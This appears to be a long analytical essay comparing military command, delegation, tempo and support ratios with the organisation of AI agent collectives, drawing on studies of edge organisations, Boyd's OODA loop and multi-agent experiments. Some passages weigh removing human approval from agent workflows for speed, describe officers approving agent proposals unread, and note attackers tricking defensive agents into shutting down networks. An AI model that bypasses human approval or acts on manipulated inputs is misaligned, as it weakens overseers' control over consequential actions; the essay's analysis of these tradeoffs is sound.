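In Dessein and Santos's model, better communication lets every specialist adapt more. They conclude that it can turn a rigid organisation into one with broader jobs and more freedom for employees, which is much closer to what advocates of network-centric warfare expected than to what Singer found. The results differ partly because messages in the model go to colleagues who have to fit their own work around a specialist's changes, whereas the drone video went to a general who could overrule the person on the ground.

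The bottom row is discouraging for very large collectives because a thousand agents who all depend on one another should hardly adapt at all unless nearly every message gets through and is understood. Self-contained units help because they reduce *m*. An organisation can also give several closely related tasks to the same specialist, who can coordinate them without sending messages. Dessein and Santos find that freedom, broad jobs and intensive communication reinforce one another, so organisations that are only somewhat adaptive tend to perform worse than both very rigid and very adaptive ones.

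Local knowledge alone does not settle who should decide. *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) shows that a centralised firm can adapt better to local conditions even when its lower-level managers know those conditions better and have almost no conflicting incentives. The example of the two copies sharing a test machine suggests how this can happen, since each copy knew the state of its own module but neither could work out from that alone whether to claim the slot.

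### A terrorist plot in seventeen pieces

Researchers have tested hierarchy against its opposite in a computer game called ELICIT. Seventeen players act as intelligence analysts who must identify the attackers, target, place and time in a fictional terrorist plot. Each player gets four of the 68 clues, and nobody can solve the plot alone.

*Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (Leweling and Nissen, 2007) reports on 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. In the hierarchy, one leader oversaw four team leaders, each with three analysts, and each team handled one of four questions. In the "edge" organisation, named for the idea of moving information and authority to an organisation's edges, nobody was in charge and anyone could work on anything.

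Players in edge groups answered about nine minutes sooner on average than players in hierarchies, in a game that could last about an hour. Their average speed score was 0.47, compared with 0.33 in hierarchies, on a scale where 1 is fastest. Accuracy was about the same, at 0.69 in edge groups and 0.66 in hierarchies.

This looks like a clear advantage for the edge, but it came entirely from sessions in which players could also send each other postcards with their current theory of the plot:

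| | Speed without postcards | Speed with postcards |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Hierarchy | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Without postcards, the hierarchy was as fast as the other kind of group. Postcards made both kinds more accurate but slowed the hierarchy by about 14 minutes, perhaps because its members could send them only to their immediate superiors and subordinates. The sessions with and without postcards also used different people. Of the two groups without postcards, one consisted mostly of doctoral students, and the members of the other had backgrounds in special operations or intelligence.

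The hierarchy's analysts also could not see the other teams' shared screens. The experiment therefore tested restricted information as much as authority. A real army could give everyone the same screens and still have a commander. Some of the better evidence comes from groups that changed structure halfway, because they kept the same members. One group was about 14 minutes faster after switching from hierarchy to edge, and another was 22.5 minutes slower after switching the other way, though it later recovered.

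In a later experiment, reported in *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*, Powley and Nissen (2009) found that the better structure depends on trust. They divided 136 military officers and government employees into groups, praised some groups for their ability and cooperation, and warned others to beware of moles and free-riders. The praised edge groups were the fastest and most accurate of all. Among the warned groups, hierarchies were faster than edge groups and about equally accurate. Trust seems to matter more to an edge organisation's performance than to a hierarchy's. This may partly answer Grant's question of why few armed forces have given up hierarchy, even though edge organisations do better in simulations of networked operations.

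### The general who moved half a battery

The stakes are much higher in real battles, but researchers can't control any of the conditions. In *How Organization Theorists Help Explain Military Power*, a summary of his own research, the political scientist Grauer (2017) argues that command structure helps explain who wins. He thinks that as armies grow and battles become more complicated, armies should give each officer fewer subordinates and let lower ranks decide more.

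His main example is Liaoyang in Manchuria, where Japan defeated Russia in 1904. The Japanese had fewer men and weapons, attacked prepared defences, and used unimaginative tactics. But each of their officers directed at most three subordinates, and junior officers could decide a good deal about how to attack. The Russian commander, General Kuropatkin, had eight direct subordinates and often bypassed them and gave orders to officers at the front. He once personally directed the repositioning of half an artillery battery. Japanese officers repeatedly found weak points, and the Russians opposite them could not respond effectively without Kuropatkin's permission. He eventually lost track of his own army's strength and ordered a retreat.

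The case fits the stale-order model well, but the Japanese had both narrower spans and more delegation, so it can't be used to test Grauer's two recommendations separately. Kuropatkin's eight subordinates were only one more than the Marine manual's rule of thumb allows, so his habit of deciding everything probably hurt him more than having too many subordinates. The two recommendations also conflict slightly, because narrower spans add levels of command, but this matters less if fewer decisions have to go up the chain.

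In *Review Essay*, a review of Grauer's book, Bateman (2017) presents a more conditional version of the theory, in which an army should adjust its spans, degree of centralisation and communications to the environment it is fighting in. The book examines one campaign from the Russo-Japanese War, one from the Chinese Civil War and two from the Korean War. Bateman praises the book for using evidence that other scholars can check. Four cases can show how command structure affects battles, but they are too few to show how often it decides them.

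### The case against delegating everything

Lythgoe agrees that American commanders control too much, but argues that delegating as much as possible would also be a mistake. His best evidence comes from the Israeli army, whose commanders decided after the 1956 Sinai campaign that they had given their brigades too much freedom. Dayan's brigades had fought almost independently in that campaign and sometimes shot at each other. In 1967, division commanders made sure that brigades supported one another, corps commanders coordinated the divisions, and the army won a spectacular victory.

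The new system allowed tighter control in some places than in others. Along the Sinai coast, General Tal improvised in response to bad intelligence and unexpected events, and his attack ended up barely resembling his plan. General Sharon tightly controlled his attack on the fortified position at Umm-Qatef. Both attacks succeeded, but Israel had also destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the first morning, so better coordination was not the only difference from 1956.

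Lythgoe also examines the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940, which admirers often cite as a triumph of initiative. General Guderian's corps had rehearsed the crossing extensively, and his staff coordinated it with a detailed written order. Three divisions crossed on 13 May, but the French stopped two of them. That night the commander of the third, General Kirchner, pushed on without orders, as Guderian would have wanted, and ended up in a narrow salient with infantry and no tanks. When the French gathered tanks to counterattack the next morning, Guderian hurried back to the river and had his staff rush a tank regiment across. It reached a key ridge just before the French did. Kirchner's initiative paid off only because Guderian could move tanks that Kirchner did not control.

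Mission command depends on shared understanding, and Lythgoe points out that this understanding decays as events diverge from what everyone expected. A commander's intent can also become outdated, though usually more slowly than a detailed order. Lythgoe proposes a repeating cycle in which the commander coordinates only as much as necessary and issues a short intent, subordinates act on their own initiative, and their reports help the commander coordinate again. He doesn't test the cycle, and admits that commanders already carry out all four steps. The cycle suits AI agents because they can repeat it every few minutes, although each new statement of intent takes up room in every agent's context.

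Hill and Niemi object to the historical claim that delegation wins wars, because the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple would have fallen apart if groups of soldiers inside them had made their own decisions. They think automation may create a similar situation, in which groups of autonomous weapons coordinate so quickly that a junior officer could not intervene without disrupting them. That would leave the meaningful human decisions to higher ranks.

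### Fifteen degrees of delegation

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (October 2026), Peng, Lin and colleagues varied delegation among five AI agents running the same model. Under centralised control, a manager planned the work, chose workers and reviewed their answers. Under decentralised control, whichever agent held a piece of work decided whether to do it, split it or pass it on.

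Peng and colleagues tested 15 settings. In the two extreme settings, the whole task went to one system. In the other 13, a coordinator split the task into pieces, sent each piece to one system or the other at random, and combined the answers. The settings varied the size of the pieces and the chance that each went to the decentralised system. The tasks were BBH (a set of reasoning puzzles), AIME (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro and RBench-T (academic questions), and SMFR (another reasoning test). They ran MMLU-Pro twice, once with agents that had gained experience on BBH and once with agents that had gained it on other MMLU-Pro questions.

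| Task | Fully centralised | Split up, almost all centralised | Best split setting | Fully decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7% | 75.0% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| AIME | 61.9% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, BBH experience | 66.2% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, same-test experience | 70.5% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 64.3% |
| RBench-T | 55.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 55.4% |
| SMFR | 24.3% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 4.2% |

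No setting was best on every task, and an intermediate setting beat both extremes in five of the six cases. This is weaker evidence for compromise than it seems, because there were 13 intermediate settings and only two extremes. With just two or three runs per setting, an intermediate one was more likely to get the highest score by chance.

The second column shows a larger problem. In that setting, only about one piece in 5,000 was due to go to the decentralised system, so the manager kept almost all its authority, yet accuracy still rose sharply in five of the six cases. Most of that gain must have come from splitting up the task and combining the answers, not from delegation, though Peng and colleagues say they could not isolate the effect of splitting.

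The effect of delegation is clearer when comparing settings that use pieces of the same size. With small pieces of the BBH puzzles, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 88.3% as the share handled by the decentralised system went from almost none to all. With larger pieces of the AIME mathematics problems, the same change lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 58.1%. The results give a developer no way to predict whether delegation would help with a new task. Larger pieces also made results less consistent from one run to the next, as one might expect when each agent has more to decide.

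### One manager for every copy

The AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a much more centralised arrangement in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025). Google's chief executive cannot supervise every employee and product, but an AI version of him could with enough hardware. Its copies could replace the middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer, all following one vision. Patel also imagined the central AI continually creating copies and absorbing what they had learned.

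The proposal answers Hill and Niemi's strongest argument for centralisation, which is that brilliant commanders are rare and technology might let armies use them in more places. An army can only connect a brilliant general to more battles, but a firm could copy a brilliant AI manager.

A single running copy would soon have more decisions than it could handle. Suppose a manager needs a minute on average to make a decision, and questions arrive at random. If 50 workers each ask one question an hour, standard queueing theory puts the average time to get an answer at six minutes. With 59 workers it is an hour, and with 60 or more the queue keeps growing. The delay comes from the manager's thinking, so faster messages would not help. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) shows that when attention is scarce, an organisation does best to coordinate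 only a few tasks through communication and leave the rest to a plan made in advance.

Thousands of copies of a manager would remove the queue, but each would have its own context. The copy in charge of payments, for example, might not know what was happening with maps. Hill and Niemi distinguish between knowing what is happening and understanding what to do about it. Copying a manager reproduces the understanding, but the copies still have to tell each other what is happening. Patel's firm would in practice delegate a great deal, even though it would have a single character.

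The stale-order model suggests that copies should delegate more than people do. A subordinate with the same judgement as its superior is less likely to choose something the superior would reject, so it has less reason to wait for permission. The superior still has to decide matters that depend on several subordinates' information, and people may want to make high-stakes decisions themselves. The copies would also share their superior's mistakes, whereas a firm with thousands of different human managers can sometimes catch a manager's mistakes.

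Absorbing what every copy has learned would go further, because the manager would then know what its subordinates know. But its knowledge would start to go out of date as soon as the copies went back to work and learned new things. If the firm had the manager absorb their experience once a day, a manager relying on that knowledge alone could be up to 24 hours out of date.

Nobody has tested the proposal at anything like this scale. Cursor's executor agent broke down when it had too many roles at once, though later models may handle several roles better. The lead in Anthropic's November run had 999 helpers, but they could coordinate without the lead.

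## Tempo and the speed of decisions

A manager can decide well on day-old information if little has changed since, but in war the enemy tries to change the situation. Soldiers call the rate at which a force decides and acts its "tempo". The best-known theory of tempo comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who retired as a colonel in 1975 and spent the next twelve years developing his ideas into a set of briefings. His slides circulated informally until Air University Press published them as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), 21 years after his death.

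### Boyd's loop

Boyd began with dogfights. He wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy quickly while turning more tightly than its opponent, because a pilot who switches manoeuvres fast enough leaves the opponent reacting to the previous one. In *Patterns of Conflict*, he extended the idea to whole armies. Each side goes through an OODA loop, in which it observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what that means, decides what to do, acts, and then observes the result.

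Orientation mattered most to Boyd. In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a later briefing, he described it as the picture of the world that people form from their heredity, culture, past experience and present circumstances. This picture affects what they notice, which options occur to them and how they act. One officer may read a report of tanks at a bridge as a raid while another reads it as the start of an offensive, and deciding quickly will not help the one who is wrong.

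People who share an orientation need to send each other fewer messages. Boyd wanted people with different skills to face a wide variety of situations together until they formed similar mental pictures and trusted each other. He thought the secret of the German command system lay in what its officers did not need to tell one another. His 1995 sketch of the loop also links orientation directly to action, bypassing the decision step, for things people can do without deliberating.

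Richards (2018) quotes the strategy scholar Frans Osinga on the simpler, popular version of Boyd's theory, in which success depends on going through the loop faster than the opponent. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an essay on AI and mission command, presents something close to this as one of Boyd's central claims.

Boyd invited this reading by writing on an early slide that to win, "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". But on the same slide he wrote that it was better still to get inside the adversary's loop, which would make one's actions seem unpredictable and cause confusion. *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) describes this as changing the situation faster than the other side can work it out, then changing it again. Deception can help cause this confusion, and a force can also confuse its enemy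 by slowing down. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings, says that Boyd never drew the familiar diagram of four arrows in a circle.

### Two hours against six

Tempo can hurt an opponent. In a hypothetical fight over a valley, one side takes two hours to get from an observation to an action, and the other takes six.

| Time | Fast side | Slow side |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Has its tanks at a mill | Sees the tanks and starts planning an attack on the mill |
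| 08:00 | Moves to a bridge | Is still planning |
| 10:00 | Moves to a crossroads | Sends out orders to attack the mill |
| 12:00 | Cuts the slow side's supply road | Attacks the empty mill |

The slow side reasons correctly from what it saw, but it attacks a place that the tanks left four hours earlier. At noon, the fast side acts on what it saw at 10:00, which is also old but still accurate because the slow side has done nothing new since then. This difference in accuracy hurts the slow side more than the fact that its opponent makes three moves for each of its own.

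Boyd expected the damage to grow. By noon the slow side's headquarters has reports of tanks at a mill, a bridge, a crossroads and its own supply road, which could describe one force or four. If working out which adds two hours, the slow side will next act at 20:00 instead of 18:00, after four more enemy moves instead of three. Boyd aimed to compress one's own time while stretching out the enemy's.

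This works only if the slow side has to respond to the other side's moves. If the slow side had dug in with plenty of supplies at the one bridge the tanks needed to cross, driving the tanks around the valley all day would have achieved little.

### France in 1940

One of Boyd's first examples was Germany's defeat of France in six weeks in 1940. The French army had expected to fight slowly. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* explains that the army's doctrine of "methodical battle" allowed commanders to rely on field telephones and couriers. The army spent only 0.15% of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939.

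Guderian's crossing of the Meuse at Sedan shows what this meant in practice. On 13 May German aircraft bombed the French positions for eight hours. The bombing caused only 56 casualties but cut the telephone cables, most of which lay in the open. At about seven in the evening, a false report spread that German tanks were approaching the village of Bulson, and much of the 55th Infantry Division fled, twelve hours before the first German tank crossed the river.

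By 20:00, the division's commander, General Lafontaine, had a plan for a counterattack. He waited for an order from his corps commander, who was out studying the ground, and did not issue his own orders until 05:00. His tanks reached the ridge at Bulson at 08:45, a few minutes after the Germans. If he had issued the orders at 20:00 and his tanks had taken just as long, they would have arrived before midnight, more than seven hours before any German tank crossed the Meuse. Darkness and the crowds of fleeing soldiers would have slowed them, but probably not by seven hours. According to Chemins de mémoire, a French government site, several other tank battalions stood ready to join the fighting at Bulson but received no orders.

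The Germans were not especially fast that night either. They had a bridge by about one in the morning but took another six hours to get the first tank across. As Boyd's theory would predict, they only had to be faster than Lafontaine. The panic fits the theory too, since the French soldiers were reacting to tanks that had not yet crossed.

But tempo does not explain why the main German attack met such a weak division. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, blames the Allies' plan before the battle. Their commander, General Gamelin, assumed that the Germans would concentrate on central Belgium and committed his best-equipped and most mobile forces to the north. An early version of his plan kept much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims, but by March 1940 he intended to send it as far as the Netherlands. The two sides were about equally strong, apart from Germany's larger air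 force, but the Germans concentrated their tanks against the Allies' weak centre.

*Case Yellow* (Porch, 2022) describes a wider debate about France's defeat in 1940. Some historians blame defeatism and deep faults in the French Republic, while others blame the particular combination of surprise, German speed and Gamelin's plan. At Sedan, at least, Gamelin's bad plan and the French army's slow tempo made each other's effects worse. A slow army can survive a surprise if it has strong reserves in the right place, and a faster French army might have moved its reserves in time.

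### The evidence for Boyd's theory

According to Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, the evidence Boyd's admirers cite most often is the kill ratio of American F-86 Sabres against MiG-15s in the Korean War, usually given as ten to one. Boyd explained the ratio with an early form of the loop. But the ratio doesn't show how much of this success came from quick decisions rather than other advantages. Beakley's *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop* defends Boyd but points out that the F-86's bubble canopy gave its pilot a much better view, so an American was more likely to see a MiG coming up from behind. That view helps a pilot observe, but it supports the value of better canopies as much as that of faster decisions. Hammond writes that the American ratio against MiGs fell to nearly one to one in Vietnam.

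Boyd's other early example was the 1976 Israeli raid that freed hostages at Entebbe in Uganda. Three striking successes cannot show how often the faster side loses. He later listed 17 campaigns that used blitzkrieg methods, including five failures, such as the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. But he did not record which side decided faster in each. He also counted the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia as a success, although the Czechoslovak army did not fight.

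According to *The Blind Strategist*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Robinson's book about Boyd argues that Boyd's historical research was flawed and led to poor conclusions. In a hostile review, Brown replies that Robinson uses the recent literature on Boyd selectively and ignores the Marine Corps's archives. Brown may be right, but that would not make Boyd's own evidence any stronger. Boyd drew some of his account of German command from General Günther Blumentritt, who had served in the German army and had reason to flatter it. Sigg's finding that junior German officers rarely acted independently makes Boyd's account harder to accept.

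Haste also causes mistakes. Suppose a decision made in two hours has a 15% chance of being seriously wrong, and one made in six hours has a 5% chance. Over six hours, the fast side makes three decisions and has a 39% chance of at least one serious mistake (1 − 0.85³). The fast side may still do better if it can correct each mistake two hours later, but not if the mistake destroys its tanks. The first German tank company to reach Bulson went ahead without the rest of its regiment, and French artillery left it with one usable tank. Boyd himself warned that speed and variety without harmony and initiative lead to chaos.

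### How delegation buys tempo

The two sides in the valley may think and drive equally fast. Suppose the slow side's reports take two hours to go up through two headquarters, a general's staff takes two hours to decide, and the order takes two hours to come down, for a total of six hours. If the commander on the spot took the same two hours to decide and did not need permission, the slow side would act as often as its enemy. Delegation removes the four hours of relaying, during which an order can go stale, without requiring anyone to think faster.

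Boyd recognised that every level of command has its own decision loop, and that higher levels take longer because they have more to consider. A platoon might change what it is doing every few minutes, while a corps changes its plan once a day. He wanted the faster loops to fit inside the slower ones, so that junior commanders could seize opportunities without losing coordination across the force.

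Units that act as soon as they are ready will often not act together. Boyd described a German mission as a contract, since the subordinate could object that the task was impossible or the resources too small. But he admitted that such a contract does not coordinate the subordinate with anyone else. He relied instead on the *Schwerpunkt* to coordinate units. The term is German for the focus of the main effort, which every unit knows and supports.

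At Sedan, Guderian made the 1st Panzer Division his main effort and gave it the heavy artillery of the divisions on either side. The 2nd Panzer Division, to the west, could not cross the river at first. Troops from the 1st then crossed, entered the 2nd's sector and captured bunkers there, which let the 2nd cross as well. The next day German aircraft mistakenly bombed the 1st in Chémery, a village it had just taken, which is a risk for any force that moves faster than the news of its movements.

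### Waiting for the slowest step

Copies of one AI model start with part of the shared orientation that Boyd wanted. Their common training gives them the equivalent of a shared heredity, culture and past experience, but their present circumstances differ.

An agent can read a report and decide what to do in seconds. A collective is much slower, because each step has to wait for the steps it depends on, and some steps don't involve an agent's decision. For example, an agent might take one minute to write a change to a program, but the tests might take 20 minutes and a person might take three hours to approve it.

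| Arrangement | Time for one step |
|---|---|
| Original arrangement | 201 minutes |
| Agent writes ten times faster | 200.1 minutes |
| Tests run twice as fast | 191 minutes |
| No human approval | 21 minutes |

If each of ten such steps depends on the one before it, the original arrangement takes 33.5 hours, however many agents the collective has. Extra agents can explore other approaches in the meantime. They can also start the next step before anyone has approved the previous one, but they will have to discard that work if the previous step is rejected.

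Waiting for a whole group is slower still. Suppose each worker has a 1% chance of taking ten times as long as usual. If the next step needs the results of 100 workers, there is a 63% chance that at least one will delay it. Cursor had this problem when each round of work took as long as its slowest worker.

Removing human approval saves by far the most time in this example, as removing the trip to headquarters did in the valley, and it carries a similar risk. People can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, as the captain did with blowing up the bridge. An AI agent can change a private copy of the code and have the change reviewed later, but it should not delete a customer's records without prior approval.

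### Tasks with no opponent

Boyd's argument hardly applies to a mathematical proof, because a theorem does not react. Anthropic's August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, but the theorem was no harder to prove on the eleventh day than on the first. Working slowly used up time and computing power, whereas in the valley slowness led one side to attack the wrong place.

If two companies race to prove the same theorem, the faster one gains only an earlier finish, because its speed does not make the other's work out of date. The slower company can take an extra day to check a lemma without the lemma becoming false.

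A break-in to a computer network is much closer to Boyd's case. Suppose an attacker's agents move to a new machine every two minutes, and the defenders need six minutes to find a compromised machine and get permission to disconnect it. The defenders will keep disconnecting machines that the attacker no longer needs. They could let their agents disconnect machines without permission, but an attacker who knew this might trick those agents into shutting down the network. An attacker can also attack the defenders' command system directly.

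Agents without an opponent can still do something similar to each other by accident. If one agent changes a shared file every two minutes and another needs six minutes to prepare its own change, the second agent's work may never fit the current version. Because the first agent isn't trying to mislead anyone, the remedy is fairly simple. The agents can work in separate copies and agree not to change the shared parts for a while. It can therefore be better for a collective to slow down its fastest members.

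### The loop in a military headquarters

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a system in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how much confidence current tests can justify in such systems. They find the OODA loop a natural starting point but too limited, because it follows a single decision-maker and leaves out who may authorise what, how levels of command interact, and how information flows between them.

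This objection applies better to the diagram than to Boyd's briefings, which do discuss levels of command. Anyone designing a collective still has to settle what the loop omits. Richard and colleagues turn instead to three questions from the command researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes: who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what.

One example is an agent that maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. The agent speeds up the observation step of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), but it also chooses which sensors to query, and so helps determine what the commander can take into account. This gives it some influence over the decision, perhaps without anyone intending it.

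Richard and colleagues also warn that delegation between agents raises the tempo and leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. They inferred such problems mainly from the properties of agents and from 240 documented testing practices, not from experiments. The warning is plausible because a person has little chance to catch an error that passes through five agents in a minute.

A human check may not work well when agents propose actions faster than an officer can review them. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites studies in which operators under pressure often followed a machine's recommendations without examining them. Suppose agents propose an action every two minutes and an officer needs ten minutes to check one. The officer can check one proposal in five and hold up the rest, or approve most of them unread. There is time for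 a ten-minute check if the enemy acts every six hours, but if a missile will arrive in five minutes, the officer has to decide beforehand what the agents may do without asking.

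## The share of effort spent on coordination and support

An officer who checks agents' proposals may prevent a disaster but does none of the work the force exists to do. Armies have a rough measure of how many people they employ in supporting jobs, called the tooth-to-tail ratio. It compares the troops whose job is to fight (the teeth) with everyone who supplies, houses or directs them (the tail). A force of 100,000 with 25,000 fighters has a ratio of one to three. Critics usually cite the ratio as a measure of waste, and they could make the same complaint about an AI collective in which many agents plan, merge and check while others write the code.

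### Who counts as a fighter

In *The Other End of the Spear*, McGrath (2007), a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, calculated the ratio for seven American deployments between 1917 and 2005. He used troop lists, official histories and tables of organisation. He classified each company by its main job but split battalions and larger units into their parts, so the headquarters and supply troops of an infantry battalion count as tail.

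McGrath divided the tail into three categories. Logistics troops supply, repair, transport and treat the fighting units. Life support troops run the bases, with jobs ranging from building camps to publishing camp newspapers. Headquarters troops direct other troops or help those who do. They include most signallers and intelligence staff. McGrath could not always separate logistics from life support, so the table combines them.

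| Force | Combat | Logistics and life support | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1918 | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| Western Europe, 1945 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Korea and Japan, 1953 | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1968 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Germany, 1974 | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| Iraq, 2005, soldiers in Iraq only | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Iraq, 2005, with contractors and Kuwait | 25% | 57% | 18% |

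The last two rows both describe the Army in Iraq in January 2005, when it had 135,000 soldiers there, about 54,000 of them in combat roles. Another 30,000 troops supported the force from Kuwait, and some 58,000 civilian contractors worked in Iraq, many of them in jobs that soldiers had done in earlier wars. The Army seems to have cut its tail sharply since 1991 if the contractors and the troops in Kuwait are left out, but counting them shows that the tail grew. The fighting units needed fuel and repairs whoever provided them, so 25% is probably the better figure for the combat share.

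The first row is also uncertain because McGrath counted all 241,613 engineers outside the divisions in 1918 as combat troops, though he noted that engineers also maintained the railways. If all of them were counted as logistics instead, the combat share would be about 40%, almost the same as in 1945. McGrath attributes the fall in the combat share between the two wars, the largest in the series, to the spread of motor vehicles, but much of it may come from how he classified the engineers. The headquarters share doubles under either classification.

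McGrath found that about 114,000 of the Army's 324,000 troops in Vietnam in April 1968 were combat troops, or roughly one for every two other soldiers. Critics often claimed there were ten support troops for every fighter. But troop lists understate support work, because commanders often take soldiers from combat units to do other jobs, which the Army calls taking them "out of hide", and the lists still show these soldiers as fighters. In Iraq, two combat brigades mainly protected the support effort by guarding bases and supply convoys.

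### What agents need instead of food

Agents need no kitchens, camps or newspapers, so a collective needs very little life support. It still needs logistics to supply computing power, electricity and storage. As in an army, the amount needed depends on the equipment. The M1 tank used three times as much fuel as the tank it replaced, and a larger model usually needs more computation per token.

In an AI collective, the equivalent of headquarters is the lead agents plus the time that workers spend reading and writing messages. The collective also has to verify its work by running tests, reviewing code or checking proofs. Verification doesn't fit well into any of McGrath's categories, because it produces no new code or theorems, yet an unchecked proof may be worthless.

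Counting agents can mislead in the same way as counting soldiers. A list of agents would show a worker that spends half its tokens on messages as a full-time worker, just as a roster can list a soldier in a combat job while he does support work. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but one model's tokens can cost many times as much as another's. A collective therefore has at least three tooth-to-tail ratios, measured in agents, tokens and money, and they can differ greatly.

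### How headquarters grew

An American infantry regiment of 1776 had 733 men, of whom 13 were officers and specialists in its headquarters. In 1861 Congress allowed a division's headquarters four staff officers. By November 1918 the headquarters of an American division had 304 people out of 28,105, or 1.1%. The divisions that the Army designed from 2004 onwards had about 1,000 headquarters soldiers in a force of about 22,000, or 4.5%. The 1,000 seems to include cooks, mechanics and signallers, so the real growth may be smaller than the rise from 1.1% to 4.5%.

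McGrath points out that headquarters grew as communications improved, although better communications might have let fewer people do the same work. Headquarters possibly grew because one that can receive more reports needs more people to read them. But the headquarters share of deployed forces fell after 1974 while communications kept improving, so technology cannot explain the whole pattern.

Some headquarters existed for reasons that had little to do with fighting. In the First World War, the Army wanted a machine-gun company for every infantry battalion, but Congress had limited the size of a regiment. Planners got around the limit by placing most of the companies in separate machine-gun battalions under brigades and divisions. The companies almost always fought alongside the infantry battalions anyway, so the machine-gun battalion headquarters had no operational purpose, but the Army kept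 them.

Pooling units to save troops can also create more headquarters. General Lesley McNair, who organised the Army's ground forces in the Second World War, kept divisions lean by putting units they needed only occasionally into a common pool. But somebody had to command the pooled units while they waited, and battalions that might operate alone needed larger headquarters. The headquarters of pooled units and separate battalions employed 145,359 people in Europe, or 42% of all headquarters troops there. Similarly, when a collective shares specialist agents between projects, the specialists are idle less often but someone has to schedule them.

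By 1974 the headquarters share in Germany had reached 38%. Senator Sam Nunn persuaded Congress to remove 18,000 non-combat posts from American forces in Europe, and the law let the services replace them with combat posts. The Army had to remove 12,175 of the posts and chose to replace them.

Americans still argue about whether such cuts are wise. An opinion piece in Defense One (2024) complains of unneeded headquarters and says that one in six soldiers is now a commissioned officer, 21% more than in 2000. War on the Rocks' *The Next Task Force Smith* instead criticises a plan to cut Army headquarters staffs by 25%. Its title refers to the ill-prepared American force that the North Koreans defeated in July 1950, after years of reductions. Counts of officers or headquarters staff can't settle the argument, because they don't measure what those people prevented or made possible.

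### The arithmetic of supervision

The minimum cost of a hierarchy is easy to calculate. Suppose 10,000 workers need supervisors, and each supervisor directs ten subordinates. The workers need 1,000 supervisors, who need 100 above them, then ten, then one. The total is 1,111 supervisors on four levels, or 10% of all the agents. Other spans give different results:

| Span of control | Supervisors | Levels of supervisors | Share of all agents |
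|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,501 | 6 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,111 | 4 | 10% |
| 30 | 347 | 3 | 3.4% |

With a span of *s*, *n* workers need about *n*/(*s* − 1) supervisors, who make up about 1/*s* of the total. This share barely changes as the collective grows, whereas the number of possible channels between members grows with the square of its size. Widening the span brings diminishing returns. With 10,000 workers, going from a span of 10 to 30 frees 764 agents for other work, but going from 30 to 100 frees only 246 more and gives each supervisor over three times as many reports to read.

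Armies devote a much larger share than this to headquarters because commanders have staffs. If each of the 1,111 supervisors had two assistants, supervisors and assistants together would number 3,333, or 25% of all agents. McGrath's headquarters category starts at the battalion, where one commander may lead a thousand soldiers, so nearly everyone in that category must be staff, clerks or signallers. A lead agent that can read reports and write orders quickly may not need assistants for those jobs.

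Supervisors' share of the budget can be very different from their share of the agents. In the hierarchy with a span of ten, supervisors are a tenth of the agents, but they would take two-thirds of the budget if each cost 18 times as much as a worker.

### Teams with no extra computing

The arithmetic gives the number of supervisors a collective needs, but it doesn't show whether a coordinated team is better than one agent working alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving teams and single agents the same computing budget across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, office work, fixing software and crafting objects in Minecraft.

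The largest improvement was in financial analysis, where a team under a lead agent scored 63.1% against 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. The largest loss was in Minecraft, where independent agents scored 17.0% against 56.8% for a single agent, a relative fall of 70.0%. The average change across all tasks and team structures was −0.3%.

One of the Minecraft tasks was to make a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations, which gave the lead three useful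 reports to combine.

Kim and colleagues also averaged their results by structure:

| Structure | Turns per task | Tasks solved | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Equals who debate | 26.1 | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Lead agent with workers | 27.7 | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Lead agent, with some debate | 44.3 | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The team with a lead needed almost four times as many turns (exchanges of reasoning and response) as a single agent to solve about the same share of tasks. Most of its effort on coordination and support brought no overall gain, although this average covers large differences between tasks.

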